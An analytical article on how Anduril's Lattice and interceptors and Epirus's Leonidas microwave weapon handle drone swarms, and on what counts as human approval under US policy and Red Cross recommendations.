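# Anduril, Epirus and Raytheon on autonomy in counter-drone defense

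## How drone swarms are intercepted and where a person approves

Counter-drone systems are the sensors, software and weapons that armed forces use to detect, track, identify and stop hostile drones. The US military calls them C-UAS, short for counter-unmanned aircraft systems. A single drone is often manageable, but it is harder to stop a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive than the defense can handle in the time it has. People commonly call any such mass of drones a swarm. Strictly, the drones in a swarm also coordinate with one another, which the drones in most mass attacks and tests do not do.

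Three American companies sell weapons for use against drone swarms. Anduril makes the Roadrunner and Anvil interceptors (missiles or drones launched to stop another aircraft) and Lattice, the software that links them to sensors and an operator. Epirus makes Leonidas, a high-power microwave weapon that disables the electronics of several drones at once. Raytheon, part of the aerospace group RTX, makes Coyote, a small interceptor launched from a tube.

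A mass drone attack may well move faster than people can deal with it, which is the usual argument for automating the weapons that defend against it. Machines may therefore have to do more of the work, but it doesn't follow that no person needs to approve the shot.

### The engagement sequence

The engagement sequence, which militaries call the kill chain, begins with detection. Radars scan the sky, radio receivers search for control signals, and cameras or microphones cover some of the gaps. Software already does nearly all of this, filtering out ground clutter and flagging whatever remains. A person decides where the sensors point and how sensitive they are, but doesn't approve anything at this stage.

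Next, tracking software joins successive detections into a path with a position, speed and heading. It also merges reports from different sensors so that one drone does not appear on the screen as three. Nobody could do this by hand with fifty drones in the air. But tracking mistakes affect later steps. If the software swaps two tracks that cross, a label meant for one aircraft ends up on the other.

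Misidentification means treating a harmless or friendly object as hostile, or a hostile one as harmless, and it mostly happens at the identification step. A detected object might be an attack drone, a friendly drone returning home, a hobbyist's quadcopter or a large bird. Software can estimate which it is from size, speed, flight path, radio emissions and camera images. Crewed military aircraft can answer a coded electronic challenge, but many small drones lack the equipment to do this. An operator can look at the camera picture and overrule the software, if there is a picture and time to look at it.

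Once the drones are tracked, software can rank them by how soon each will reach something valuable, match each to a weapon, and show a recommendation on the screen. A person can approve or reject the recommendation before the system acts, and most of the argument about human control concerns this step.

After the weapon fires, what a person can still do depends on the type of weapon. An operator may be able to call off an interceptor in flight if the radio link holds, but can't call back a cannon shell or a microwave pulse, which arrives at the speed of light. The sensors then check the result. If the target is still flying, the software can propose a second shot, so the designers must decide beforehand whether the original approval covers it.

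A single company rarely supplies the whole sequence. Elliott (2026) reported for the US Army, in *Defeating the swarm*, that American and British units networked more than 50 industry technologies at the Project Flytrap exercise in Lithuania in the spring of 2026. The units tested these technologies, including radars, radio-frequency weapons and interceptors, against a live opposing force. So when a company advertises "machine speed", the phrase means only that a machine carries out some part of the sequence faster than a person could. For example, a system can track and rank targets at machine speed and then wait for a person to press a button.

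### What counts as approval

Under per-target approval, a person authorizes the attack on each drone separately. Under group approval, a person authorizes one engagement that covers several drones or a defined area. Under supervised autonomy, the system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Supervised autonomy differs from per-target or group approval mainly in that the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. The supervisor can stop it only if there is enough time to act. If the weapon shoots two seconds after classifying a track, the supervisor can probably stop it before it makes ten mistakes, but not before it makes the first.

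These arrangements roughly match the popular terms "human in the loop" (the person must consent) and "human on the loop" (the person can intervene). The terms describe how a force uses a weapon as much as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius, an attack drone that the company has marketed with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision on each engagement. The same aircraft could fall into either category, depending on its settings and the orders given.

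### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Sellers use the word "autonomous" for at least three abilities, and only one of them removes a person from the decision to attack.

An aircraft can take off, follow a route, avoid obstacles and land without a pilot at the controls, as delivery drones do. This ability does not affect who chooses the target.

An interceptor may guide itself after launch. Heat-seeking missiles have done so since the 1950s. A person picks the target, and the missile's own sensor steers it there. According to Just Security, earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 attack drone could keep pursuing an already selected target even after losing their data link.

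A system may also choose targets and attack them. Israel's Harpy has searched for and destroyed enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, without a person approving each one. Of the three abilities, only this one makes a weapon autonomous in the sense that lawyers and critics argue about, but "autonomous intercept" in a brochure could refer to any of them.

### An illustrative saturation attack

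In this invented example, fifty drones fly toward a base at 50 meters per second, and the defenders detect them 5 kilometers away, 100 seconds before they arrive. The last interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, so the operator has 80 seconds to approve shots. At 5 seconds per approval, one operator can approve shots at 16 drones, and the other 34 get through.

As a formula, the number of approvals is

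(detection range ÷ drone speed − interceptor flight time) ÷ time per approval.

Every term can change, and so can the number of operators. The table alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Time left for approvals | Approvals possible | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 s | 16 | 34 |
| Detection at 15 km | 280 s | 56 | 0 |
| Four operators who divide the sky | 80 s each | 64 | 0 |
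| Drones fly at 100 m/s | 30 s | 6 | 44 |
| Identification takes the first 30 s | 50 s | 10 | 40 |

A single operator can approve each target individually only if the drones are detected at least 13.5 kilometers away. Detection range depends on the terrain, the sensor and the size of the drone. Small drones flying low behind hills or buildings are hard to see from far away, so the pessimistic rows are worth taking seriously.

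If the operator instead approves all fifty drones as a group and takes 10 seconds to do it, 70 seconds remain for launching. The battery must then fire every 1.4 seconds to launch fifty interceptors in time. If its launcher needs 5 seconds between shots, it fires only 14. Removing the person entirely would raise that to 16, the same number the lone operator managed by approving drones one by one, because the launcher was the constraint in both cases. Ammunition also sets a limit, however fast anyone decides. A battery with 24 interceptors can stop at most 24 drones if each interceptor can hit only one. These figures also assume that every shot hits. If one in five misses, fifty interceptors leave about ten drones flying.

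The argument from speed therefore depends on late detection, near-simultaneous arrival, few operators, a separate approval for each drone, and a weapon that can fire faster than people can approve. When all of these hold, per-target approval fails badly. But that failure supports group approval as much as it supports no approval, since the two differ by 10 seconds in this example.

The case for supervised autonomy is stronger when defenders lack even those 10 seconds. If they detect the drones at 1.5 kilometers, they have 30 seconds, and a group approval plus the interceptor's flight takes all of it. The case is also stronger when drones keep arriving from new directions, because one approval cannot sensibly cover them all. Five seconds per drone may also be too short for a meaningful check. The operator may do little more than agree with the software, which takes time and catches few errors.

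### The American rules

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the situation.

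Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive when telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive neither required a human in the loop nor used that phrase. The 2023 policy section doesn't require one either, and it includes a category for weapons that attack while an operator only supervises.

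The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the Department's examples of a group include a particular flight of enemy aircraft. On a natural reading, a weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator approves an attack on fifty drones already on the screen, but appears autonomous if the operator approves an attack on anything that enters a zone in the next ten minutes, because the operator has not selected a particular group. Just Security notes that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. It also asks what happens to the approval if a formation of tanks scatters before the weapons arrive, and drones can scatter much faster.

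Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this review for operator-supervised systems that attack "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This waiver covers the defense of staffed installations and of vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board. A separate clause covers the supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another waives the review for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and does not mention supervision. A microwave weapon might plausibly qualify under this clause.

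So the Department has already accepted supervised autonomy for the situation in the arithmetic above. It waives a layer of review in Washington, but the weapon must still pass realistic testing, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A commander's rules of engagement may also require per-target approval for a weapon that could work without it. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts saw the 2023 text as a clarification with no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted much more, including transparent reviews, national legislation and an international treaty.

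The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the wording quoted above is from the January 2023 version. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a quick rewrite would shorten testing or limit operators' judgment. A Senate committee's draft would put some of the testing rules into law, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called its path through Congress uncertain.

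Hegseth has also pushed to speed up approvals to buy, field and employ counter-drone equipment, which take weeks or months. Shortening them does not change who authorizes a shot. His September 2026 memo targeted slow radio-spectrum permissions and safety reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a corrected version dated November 5, he told officials to record any delayed or denied counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

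### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war, called for binding international law on autonomous weapons in a May 2021 position paper. It defines them much as the Pentagon does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The United States instead has a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

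The committee recommends that states ban autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of their operation, and on the situations in which they are used, with a preference for places where no civilians are present. It also recommends requiring that people be able to supervise these weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off.

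A weapon that attacks only incoming drones and missiles falls outside the ban on targeting people, but it could still fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, for instance if its software changed its own targeting during use. If neither ban applies, whether the weapon is acceptable depends on how it fits the limits. A ship at sea that switches on an automatic mode for the few minutes of a missile attack, with an officer at the console, fits them fairly comfortably, while a system that runs day and night beside a civilian airport does not.

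One of the committee's suggested limits on targets would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This limit is harder to apply to small drones than to missiles. A cruise missile plainly qualifies, but an off-the-shelf quadcopter becomes a military object only through how someone uses it, and civilians nearby may be flying the same model.

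## Anduril: one operator directing many interceptors

Anduril sells much of the engagement sequence as a package, and other companies' equipment can also connect to its Lattice software. Lattice therefore shapes what an operator sees before approving a shot and how much work the approval takes.

### How Lattice, Anvil and Roadrunner work

In an interview with Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Anduril's president and chief strategy officer, Christian Brose, described what Lattice does in air defense. It uses radar feeds, camera images and intercepted radio signals to detect objects and estimate what each one is, separating birds from drones and civilian aircraft from military ones. It then directs the sensors to keep tracking each object, and can assign a weapon to attack one "if that's the intent of the human operator". Brose said the military calls this a fire-control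 system "because you are literally controlling acts of violence through software".

According to a company release published by ASDNews, *Anduril Demos Connected Defense on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2025), Anduril used Lattice in Estonia in 2025 to combine data from two Estonian military radars, a Ukrainian network that recognizes drones by their sound, and a commercial drone-tracking feed. A drone that flies too low for radar may still be loud enough for the microphones to detect. American and Estonian command posts all received the combined data at once, so a wrong label would also have reached all of them at once.

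Anvil is a quadcopter that rams small drones. It tracks a target by itself and intercepts "with human operator command", according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026). The operator gives that command through Lattice after someone has designated the track as hostile. Another version carries an explosive charge, according to Demarest's *Anduril unveils Anvil-M counter-drone kit that can defeat smaller UAS* (2023).

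Roadrunner-M is a faster weapon for more distant targets, including cruise missiles. The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover* describes an aircraft that takes off vertically from a box called a nest, flies on two small jet engines and carries an explosive warhead. A radar or camera elsewhere gives it the target's rough location, and it then uses its own sensors to find the target and plot a path to it. If the operator calls off the attack, it flies home, lands upright and can take off again within minutes. In 2023, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, put the price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company intends one person to launch, manage and recover several Roadrunners.

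### "Launch without regret"

When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner in 2023, Brose said its benefit was that "you can launch without regret". Launching an ordinary missile more or less commits the operator to attacking. An operator who waits to be sure may run out of time, and one who fires early may waste the missile or hit the wrong aircraft. With Roadrunner-M, the operator can launch as soon as a sensor detects a possible threat, examine the object through Roadrunner's sensors, and then decide whether to attack it or recall the interceptor. Anduril's press release said this gives operators "more information and time to assess the target and rules of engagement".

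Here the machine does the flying so that a person can take longer to decide, whereas the usual argument for automation is that people are too slow. This approach works well for one or a handful of doubtful objects, but it helps much less in a saturation attack. In the earlier example of fifty drones, launching on detection would save the 20 seconds reserved for the interceptor's flight, which would raise the number of individual approvals from 16 to at most 20. The defenders would also need at least $5 million worth of Roadrunners to send one after each drone.

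Bloomberg watched Anduril demonstrate its Roadrunner-M interceptor at Jackass Flats, Nevada, in November 2023, and The War Zone summarized Bloomberg's account. One of Anduril's sensor towers spotted a target drone and sent its speed and trajectory to Lattice. The test pilot looked at an image of the drone, manually marked it as hostile and launched the Roadrunner-M, which sent back its own images as it flew. The pilot then gave a separate order to attack. Anduril wanted to show the interceptor landing afterwards, so it did not shoot the target down and used a proximity sensor to register the success.

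So a person identified the target and later approved the attack on it, which is a fairly demanding form of per-target approval. But the pilot was handling only one target and one interceptor, and presumably knew that a test drone was coming. The test therefore doesn't show how many such decisions the same pilot could make in a minute.

AVweb's *Drone Hunting Jet Drone Unveiled* quotes Brose telling WIRED that there has to be "human agency for identifying and classifying a threat" and "human accountability for any action that gets taken against that threat". Human agency in identifying a threat seems to require that a person look at each target, or at least each group of targets. Accountability requires less, because a commander who switches on a system that fires by itself is still accountable for what it does.

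According to Anduril's profile on IDGA, a defense events site, the company's counter-drone system "automates the detect-track-identify phases of the kill chain". Even in the identify phase, the software most likely proposes an identity and the operator confirms it, much as the pilot did in Nevada.

### From more time to more speed

In December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on counter-drone defense, in which AI models would help to "reduce the burden on human operators". The phrase could describe either software that merges five screens into one or software that takes over the decision. That month, *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* (2024) reported that Anduril was opening its software to outside companies to let them share data and speed up battlefield decisions.

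The Army then chose Anduril in a competition for counter-drone fire-control software, according to an October announcement, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025). In November, Anduril said that Lattice would become the fire-control platform for the Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M) program, and promised that a single operator could "manage multiple threats simultaneously" (*Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program*, ASDNews, 2025).

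Anduril won an $87 million contract in March 2026. Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had selected Lattice as the common command software for any counter-drone system bought through the government's marketplace. Lattice's approval process may therefore affect many weapons that Anduril doesn't make.

Critics say that Anduril advertises Lattice as faster than human judgment. Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*, an article on an Ohio news site, attributes to the company the phrase "machine speed" for kill-chain decisions and an "explicit framing" of Lattice as faster than human decision loops. But the November 2025 release uses "machine speed" for how quickly military infrastructure should evolve, and it is the attacking drones that it says can strike "before human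 decision loops close". The release also says that current systems can't "execute kill-chain decisions at the speed required", so a reader could fairly conclude that Anduril wants Lattice to do so.

Brose came much closer to the critics' version in May 2026, when he told Douthat that air defense has to identify threats, target them and assign weapons "in a matter of seconds", faster than people can keep up with. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023, because if a person must identify and classify every threat, the sequence can't run faster than that person does.

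Distance may explain part of the difference. Roadrunner can meet a target far from the base, where there is time to look at it, while the last defenses around the base have only seconds. Group approval could also explain some of it. Brose didn't spell out either reason, but he said the military would set a "far higher bar" for autonomy in a weapon sent out to hunt targets than in air defense, where the people under attack may be too slow to protect themselves. He also correctly noted that Pentagon policy does not forbid automating the kill chain.

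### Test results and field use

In a November 2025 release, Anduril reported a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The company said that Lattice integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and weapon within hours, and that the live-fire intercepts hit four targets in four attempts. DefenseScoop (2025) published the same figures, quoting the release. Four hits are encouraging but don't establish much, because a system that hits half the time would still hit all four targets in one trial out of sixteen. Anduril also doesn't say in the release whether the targets arrived together or what the operator approved, so the result is little evidence for the promise that one person can handle several threats.

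Flytrap 5.0, the spring 2026 exercise in Lithuania, was a larger test. According to Free Press, it linked more than 30 sensors and weapons through Lattice and ended with live-fire intercepts. During the exercise, companies that had never used Lattice connected their equipment in hours, which Anduril says would normally take weeks or months.

The Army evaluated IBCS-M there as the common interface for counter-drone equipment. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) reports that an Army team collected instrumented data and combined it with soldiers' feedback. This is much better evidence than a company demonstration, but the article gives no hit rates or misidentification rates. Lattice returned to Yuma in September 2026 for a US Northern Command exercise, its first in that series of demonstrations (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's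 Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).

There is decent evidence that Anduril can connect a lot of equipment quickly, but much less that one operator can use it to judge many targets well.

The clearest public example of field use in 2026 involved jamming. Northern Command has a team of 11 soldiers with an Anduril kit that includes Lattice, Anvil interceptors and the Pulsar jammer. Military Times (2026) reported that the kit defeated a drone threat over a "strategic" American installation within hours of the start of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran on February 28. A spokesperson said the kit "engaged its jamming protocol" (DefenseScoop, *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base*, 2026). There had been several incursions, but the command had "not determined nefarious intent".

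Weeks later, the military still could not say whether those drones were hostile, so an operator with a few seconds to decide on approval could hardly have known. Jamming a harmless drone is also usually a smaller mistake than ramming it or blowing it up. As of May 2026, the Marine Corps had likewise used only non-kinetic means at the five bases where it had installed Anduril's system, although it had destroyed several small drones with Anvil in a test at Yuma that March.

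Brose said Pulsar had done "remarkably well" at protecting American bases and aircraft in the Iran campaign. Roadrunner has been in combat evaluation since January 2024, according to Anduril's statements in the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, and the Pentagon ordered more than 500 that October. Everstine reported in *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers* that the Navy had put Roadrunner and Raytheon's Coyote on four destroyers and was expanding such installations after "some real-world successes in the Middle East". It is unclear how many of those successes, if any, were Roadrunner's.

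Anduril has also had failures, some of which the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Douthat asked Brose about several, including a counter-drone test in Oregon that reportedly started a 22-acre wildfire and Ukraine's reported decision to stop using some of the company's drones after battlefield failures. Brose denied a report of an engine fire in a prototype jet and did not discuss the wildfire. He said Anduril fails "every single day" because it tests its products until they break, and that nobody's equipment has worked perfectly in Ukraine.

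This is a reasonable defense of the company's engineering methods. But Brose also called autonomous systems "very finicky" and said they need some retraining in a new environment. Software that identifies drones well in the Arizona desert may do worse over a Lithuanian forest, and the operator may have no way of noticing.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Free Press argues that a person's authorization can become "a procedural checkbox on a decision the software has already effectively made". By the time the operator sees a recommendation, he or she may have little left to decide and little time to decide it.

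Douthat raised a similar worry with Brose. He suggested that the military might keep requiring human approval for offensive weapons, but that the person could become a "rubber stamp" because no midlevel soldier wants to be the one who says no to the AI. Brose replied that it depends on context. He could imagine the United States using lethal autonomous weapons in a declared war zone, where the military has warned civilians to stay away, so mistakes are less likely.

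That argument supports letting machines decide in certain places, but it doesn't address the worry that a person might remain in the process and add nothing. It also applies poorly to the bases inside the United States where Northern Command and the Marines use Anduril's equipment, because those bases are not in declared war zones and a hobbyist may well be flying a drone nearby.

Anduril's better reply is the one Brose gave in 2023. The Nevada pilot saw an image of the drone before marking it as hostile and could have recalled the interceptor after a closer look. An operator with that kind of evidence and a real chance to change course is doing more than giving formal approval. But the critics are right that nothing guarantees the same conditions when thirty targets appear at once. An exercise could settle much of this by mixing friendly and civilian drones with hostile ones, mislabeling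 a few on purpose, and counting how many of the wrong labels operators catch.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects more specifically to generative models, which she considers too unreliable for this role. Her objection applies more to the OpenAI partnership than to Lattice as a whole, since merging radar tracks doesn't require a language model. Even a model that only summarizes the situation for an operator could do harm if it left out a detail that would have made the operator hesitate. Brose accepts the general point. "You don't want a drone or an autonomous system that hallucinates," he told Douthat, and he expects the military's training and testing to weed out systems that do.

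Luckey objects on moral grounds to insisting that humans make the decisions. He argues that if a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than a person, keeping the person in charge leads to more deaths, even if everyone feels better about it. He has said in interviews that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", though he was talking about AI weapons in general, not drone defense in particular.

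The argument is sound, but it depends on the machine making fewer mistakes. Testing this for Lattice would mean comparing how often the software, an unaided operator, and the two together misidentify a drone. The published results from Yuma and Flytrap contain no such comparison. Brose says that both Anduril's analysis and the government's favor people and machines working together over either alone.

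### Responsibility for mistakes

Free Press asks who is responsible if Lattice helps to destroy the wrong aircraft: the operator who approved the shot in seconds, the engineers who wrote the software, or the Army managers who certified it. Responsibility is harder than usual to assign because Lattice's parts come from so many companies. In a network like the one in Estonia, a microphone from one supplier could misidentify a drone, Anduril's software could merge the error into a track, and a third company's interceptor could hit the target.

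Brose's 2023 principle of human accountability implies that a person must answer for the attack, but it doesn't specify who. The operator is the obvious candidate, but may have had the least opportunity to discover the error. A fairer division of responsibility would depend on records of what each sensor reported, what the software recommended and what the operator could see at the time.

Brose gave a fuller account of the company's role in 2026, when Douthat asked him about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Early that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that such a limit was unworkable, giving the example of a drone swarm arriving at night, and said that Anthropic had offered an exception for that case. This is only the Pentagon's side of the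 negotiation, but if it is accurate, even a company that objected to autonomous weapons was willing to treat defense against drones differently.

Luckey thinks the government should decide such questions, and Brose agrees. Brose told Douthat that a company can decline to work with the military, but one that does work with it shouldn't "try to veto individual use cases". He trusts the law, Congress and the Pentagon's own caution to set the limits. But on this view, his statement that "there has to be human agency" can only describe how Anduril prefers people to use its products. By his reasoning, Anduril shouldn't try to stop the Pentagon if it wanted to run Lattice with less human involvement than the pilot had in Nevada.

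## Epirus: a microwave field that disables many drones at once

Anduril's interceptors attack one drone each, so an operator or a computer has to pick out that drone first. Epirus, a California company founded in 2018, sells Leonidas, a weapon that can work without this step. It fills part of the sky with microwaves, which may disable the electronics of any drone that flies through them. A person may then have to approve an area of sky rather than a specific drone.

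### How Leonidas works

Leonidas is a phased array, an antenna made of many small transmitters. Software can steer their combined beam without moving the antenna, by shifting the timing of each transmitter's signal. A motor can also turn the whole array. The Army's version has about 150 amplifier modules built with gallium nitride, a semiconductor that handles a lot of power in a small space.

A drone's wires and circuit boards act as antennas, so the microwaves induce currents in its wiring, motors and computer until something overloads and the drone falls. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, formerly Raytheon's chief engineer for electronic warfare, said in an interview for Arena's *Principals* that jammers go in through a drone's "front door", its radio link, while Leonidas uses "the back door".

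Leonidas emits unusually long pulses. According to TWZ's *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave*, traditional microwave weapons send a very powerful pulse lasting about 10 nanoseconds. A Leonidas pulse lasts up to a millisecond, 100,000 times as long. Lowery said the longer exposure disrupts the electronics until they shut down, and he prefers to call the weapon "weaponized electromagnetic interference".

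The distance at which the system can upset a drone grows roughly in proportion to the number of synchronized modules, because their fields add together and the combined field weakens in proportion to distance. Lowery gives the same rule of thumb, that ten modules reach a tenth as far as a hundred. He expected the second generation, unveiled in July 2025, to reach 2.5 times as far as the first in a package of the same size. It can fire for up to 30 minutes on batteries alone, and he put the price at $10 million to $20 million per system.

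### The one-to-many argument

Epirus uses the term "one-to-many" for a weapon that affects several drones at once. "One missile to one threat does not scale," Lowery told Arena. A base with ten of Raytheon's Coyote missiles would quickly run out, he said, whatever the missiles cost. In *One Burst, Dozens Down* (Magill, 2025), the company made a similar case against lasers, adding that they need clear skies and sustained tracking.

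Lowery also says that jamming the control signal works only on drones that are controlled by radio. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot, and others can navigate by themselves. He is right about the control signal, but if a self-navigating drone relies on satellite positioning, jamming can still block its receiver.

Most of this concerns ammunition and physics, not who approves the firing.

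By his own figures, Leonidas depends heavily on hitting drones together. He told TWZ that it might typically take four seconds to engage one drone, and that the Army wants it for the innermost layer of defense, around a kilometer deep. A drone flying at 50 meters per second, the speed in the earlier invented attack, crosses that layer in 20 seconds. Leonidas could therefore stop only five drones if it engaged them one at a time, while the lone operator in that example had time to approve 16 shots.

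How many drones Leonidas can stop also depends on their spacing. Lowery didn't explain why an engagement takes four seconds when a pulse lasts a thousandth of a second. Aiming, repeated pulses and checking the result could all contribute. If each new direction takes another four seconds, Leonidas can deal with about five groups in 20 seconds, however many drones are in each group. Fifty drones in a tight cluster would then be easier to stop than ten arriving separately from all sides. Lowery says the array can scan in microseconds, so Leonidas could deal with many more groups in that time if a single pulse in each direction were enough.

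### The Indiana and fiber-optic tests

The main public evidence comes from a demonstration at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on August 26, 2025. Epirus (2025) reported that a first-generation Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown in five scenarios. It brought down two groups of three drones approaching from opposite directions, one group after the other. It disabled one of two drones flying close together while sparing the other, then disabled the second as well. It dropped a single drone into a chosen safe zone and stopped three drones at different ranges at the same time. In the last scenario, it disabled 49 drones with one pulse.

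The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because drones hit by the same pulse aren't separate tests. The company's description implies about seven engagements. A weapon that failed in one engagement out of ten would still succeed in all seven almost half the time.

Epirus chose the audience and, in its own words, "optimized" the event "for in-person viewing". According to Militarnyi's *Leonidas*, Axios sent the only journalists and reported that all 49 quadcopters dropped almost instantly. It is less clear how hard they were to hit, because Epirus didn't say whether they hovered or how far away they were. Drones in demonstrations often hover in a bunch in front of the weapon, while real attackers would probably come in fast and spread out.

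Epirus's best evidence from Indiana is that the two groups of three drones flew in from different sides, though six drones hardly make a saturation attack. The Army's engineering test of the first-generation system in April 2024 is better evidence. It used "increasingly complex flight patterns", according to Defense and Munitions, but the Army doesn't appear to have published the results. In a sponsored Breaking Defense interview, *High-power microwave ‘force field’ knocks drone swarms from sky*, Lowery claimed "100-percent effectiveness" in Army testing. The official who led a separate Pentagon trial at Yuma was more reserved, saying that microwave weapons from Epirus, Raytheon and Leonardo DRS had varying degrees of success, according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*. That description doesn't show how well Epirus's weapon performed.

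In January, Epirus (2026) released video of a Leonidas disabling a drone guided by fiber-optic cable at a US government test site the month before. One drone is enough to show that the weapon can work without a radio link to attack, and Lowery's argument depends on this. However, a single success is weak evidence of reliability, and Epirus gave neither the range nor the number of attempts.

### Approving a zone instead of a target

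According to TWZ's summary of Lowery's explanation, the Leonidas field "does not target specific drones or even swarms". Drones fly into it on their way to something else. An operator who uses it this way can't approve each target, but can approve engaging all drones in a defined area for a set period, such as one section of sky for the next two minutes.

The operator then has to judge whether anything harmless is in the zone or might enter it before the field is switched off, rather than whether a particular drone is hostile. A person can judge this fairly well for thirty seconds over an empty valley, but it is much harder for half an hour beside a town. The second-generation system's batteries would let the field run that long.

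Approving a zone would probably make the weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, though Epirus could reply that a steady field doesn't "select" targets any more than an electric fence does. That may be a reasonable reading of the definition, but the field would still disable a harmless drone that flew into it.

Operators can also use Leonidas selectively. In the Indiana test with two neighboring drones, an audience member chose which one to disable first. Stopping both drones this way took two engagements, so sparing a friendly aircraft in the middle of a swarm may reduce the advantage of disabling many drones at once.

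Approving a zone is at least quick. Drones detected five kilometers away and flying at 50 meters per second take 80 seconds to reach the last kilometer, ample time for one decision. Lowery's favorite examples allow far less time. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. At the same speed, drones released 1.5 kilometers from a target would reach the last kilometer in ten seconds. A commander worried about such an attack might want the field to switch on by itself, or might approve it hours in advance, before anyone can know what will be flying.

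A mistaken use of the beam would affect more than drones. In the sponsored interview, Lowery said that high-power microwaves affect "anything with electronics in it", including car motors, night-vision goggles and computers. A base in the open therefore can't send the beam across its own grounds, so it needs five or six systems around it. At Lowery's prices, those would cost $50 million to $120 million.

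Epirus replies that software limits where the beam goes. Lowery said the firing software has lockouts and "keep out zones", according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps awards Epirus $11M for high-powered microwave program, company says* (2026). Autonomy Global's *Epirus, Digital Force Technologies Partner to Develop Non-Kinetic Counter UAS Kill-Chain* describes safe zones that the operator defines. These should work for a hospital or a parked aircraft, because its position is known beforehand. They don't protect a rescue helicopter that enters the area approved for firing unless a sensor detects it and a person or the software stops the firing.

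Two laser incidents show how easily this can go wrong even with one object in view. Scoles (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* that US border officers in Texas fired a laser that February at a supposed drone that might have been a party balloon. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency. The Pentagon has since picked five bases inside the United States, where civilian aircraft may well be nearby, for a trial of lasers and microwaves.

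### Who authorizes the microwave

In March 2026 Epirus, General Dynamics Land Systems and the self-driving truck company Kodiak AI unveiled a truck that carries Leonidas. In their announcement, which ASDNews published, they called it "fully autonomous" and said it "can be operated without human intervention or teleoperated".

That phrase describes how the vehicle operates. Either Kodiak's software or a person using remote control drives the truck, and the companies describe it moving to intercept points and patrolling a perimeter. Autonomy here means traveling without a driver. But the companies also wrote of "autonomous critical point defense", which a reader could understandably misread as meaning that the truck decides when to fire.

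Epirus doesn't appear to have said who authorizes firing the microwave. In August Epirus (2026) announced an $11 million Marine Corps contract for another "autonomy-enabled" vehicle-mounted system, and again didn't say who would approve firing. An Epirus spokesperson called the truck a "proof-of-concept", according to Roaten in *Epirus unveils new directed energy weapon AGV*.

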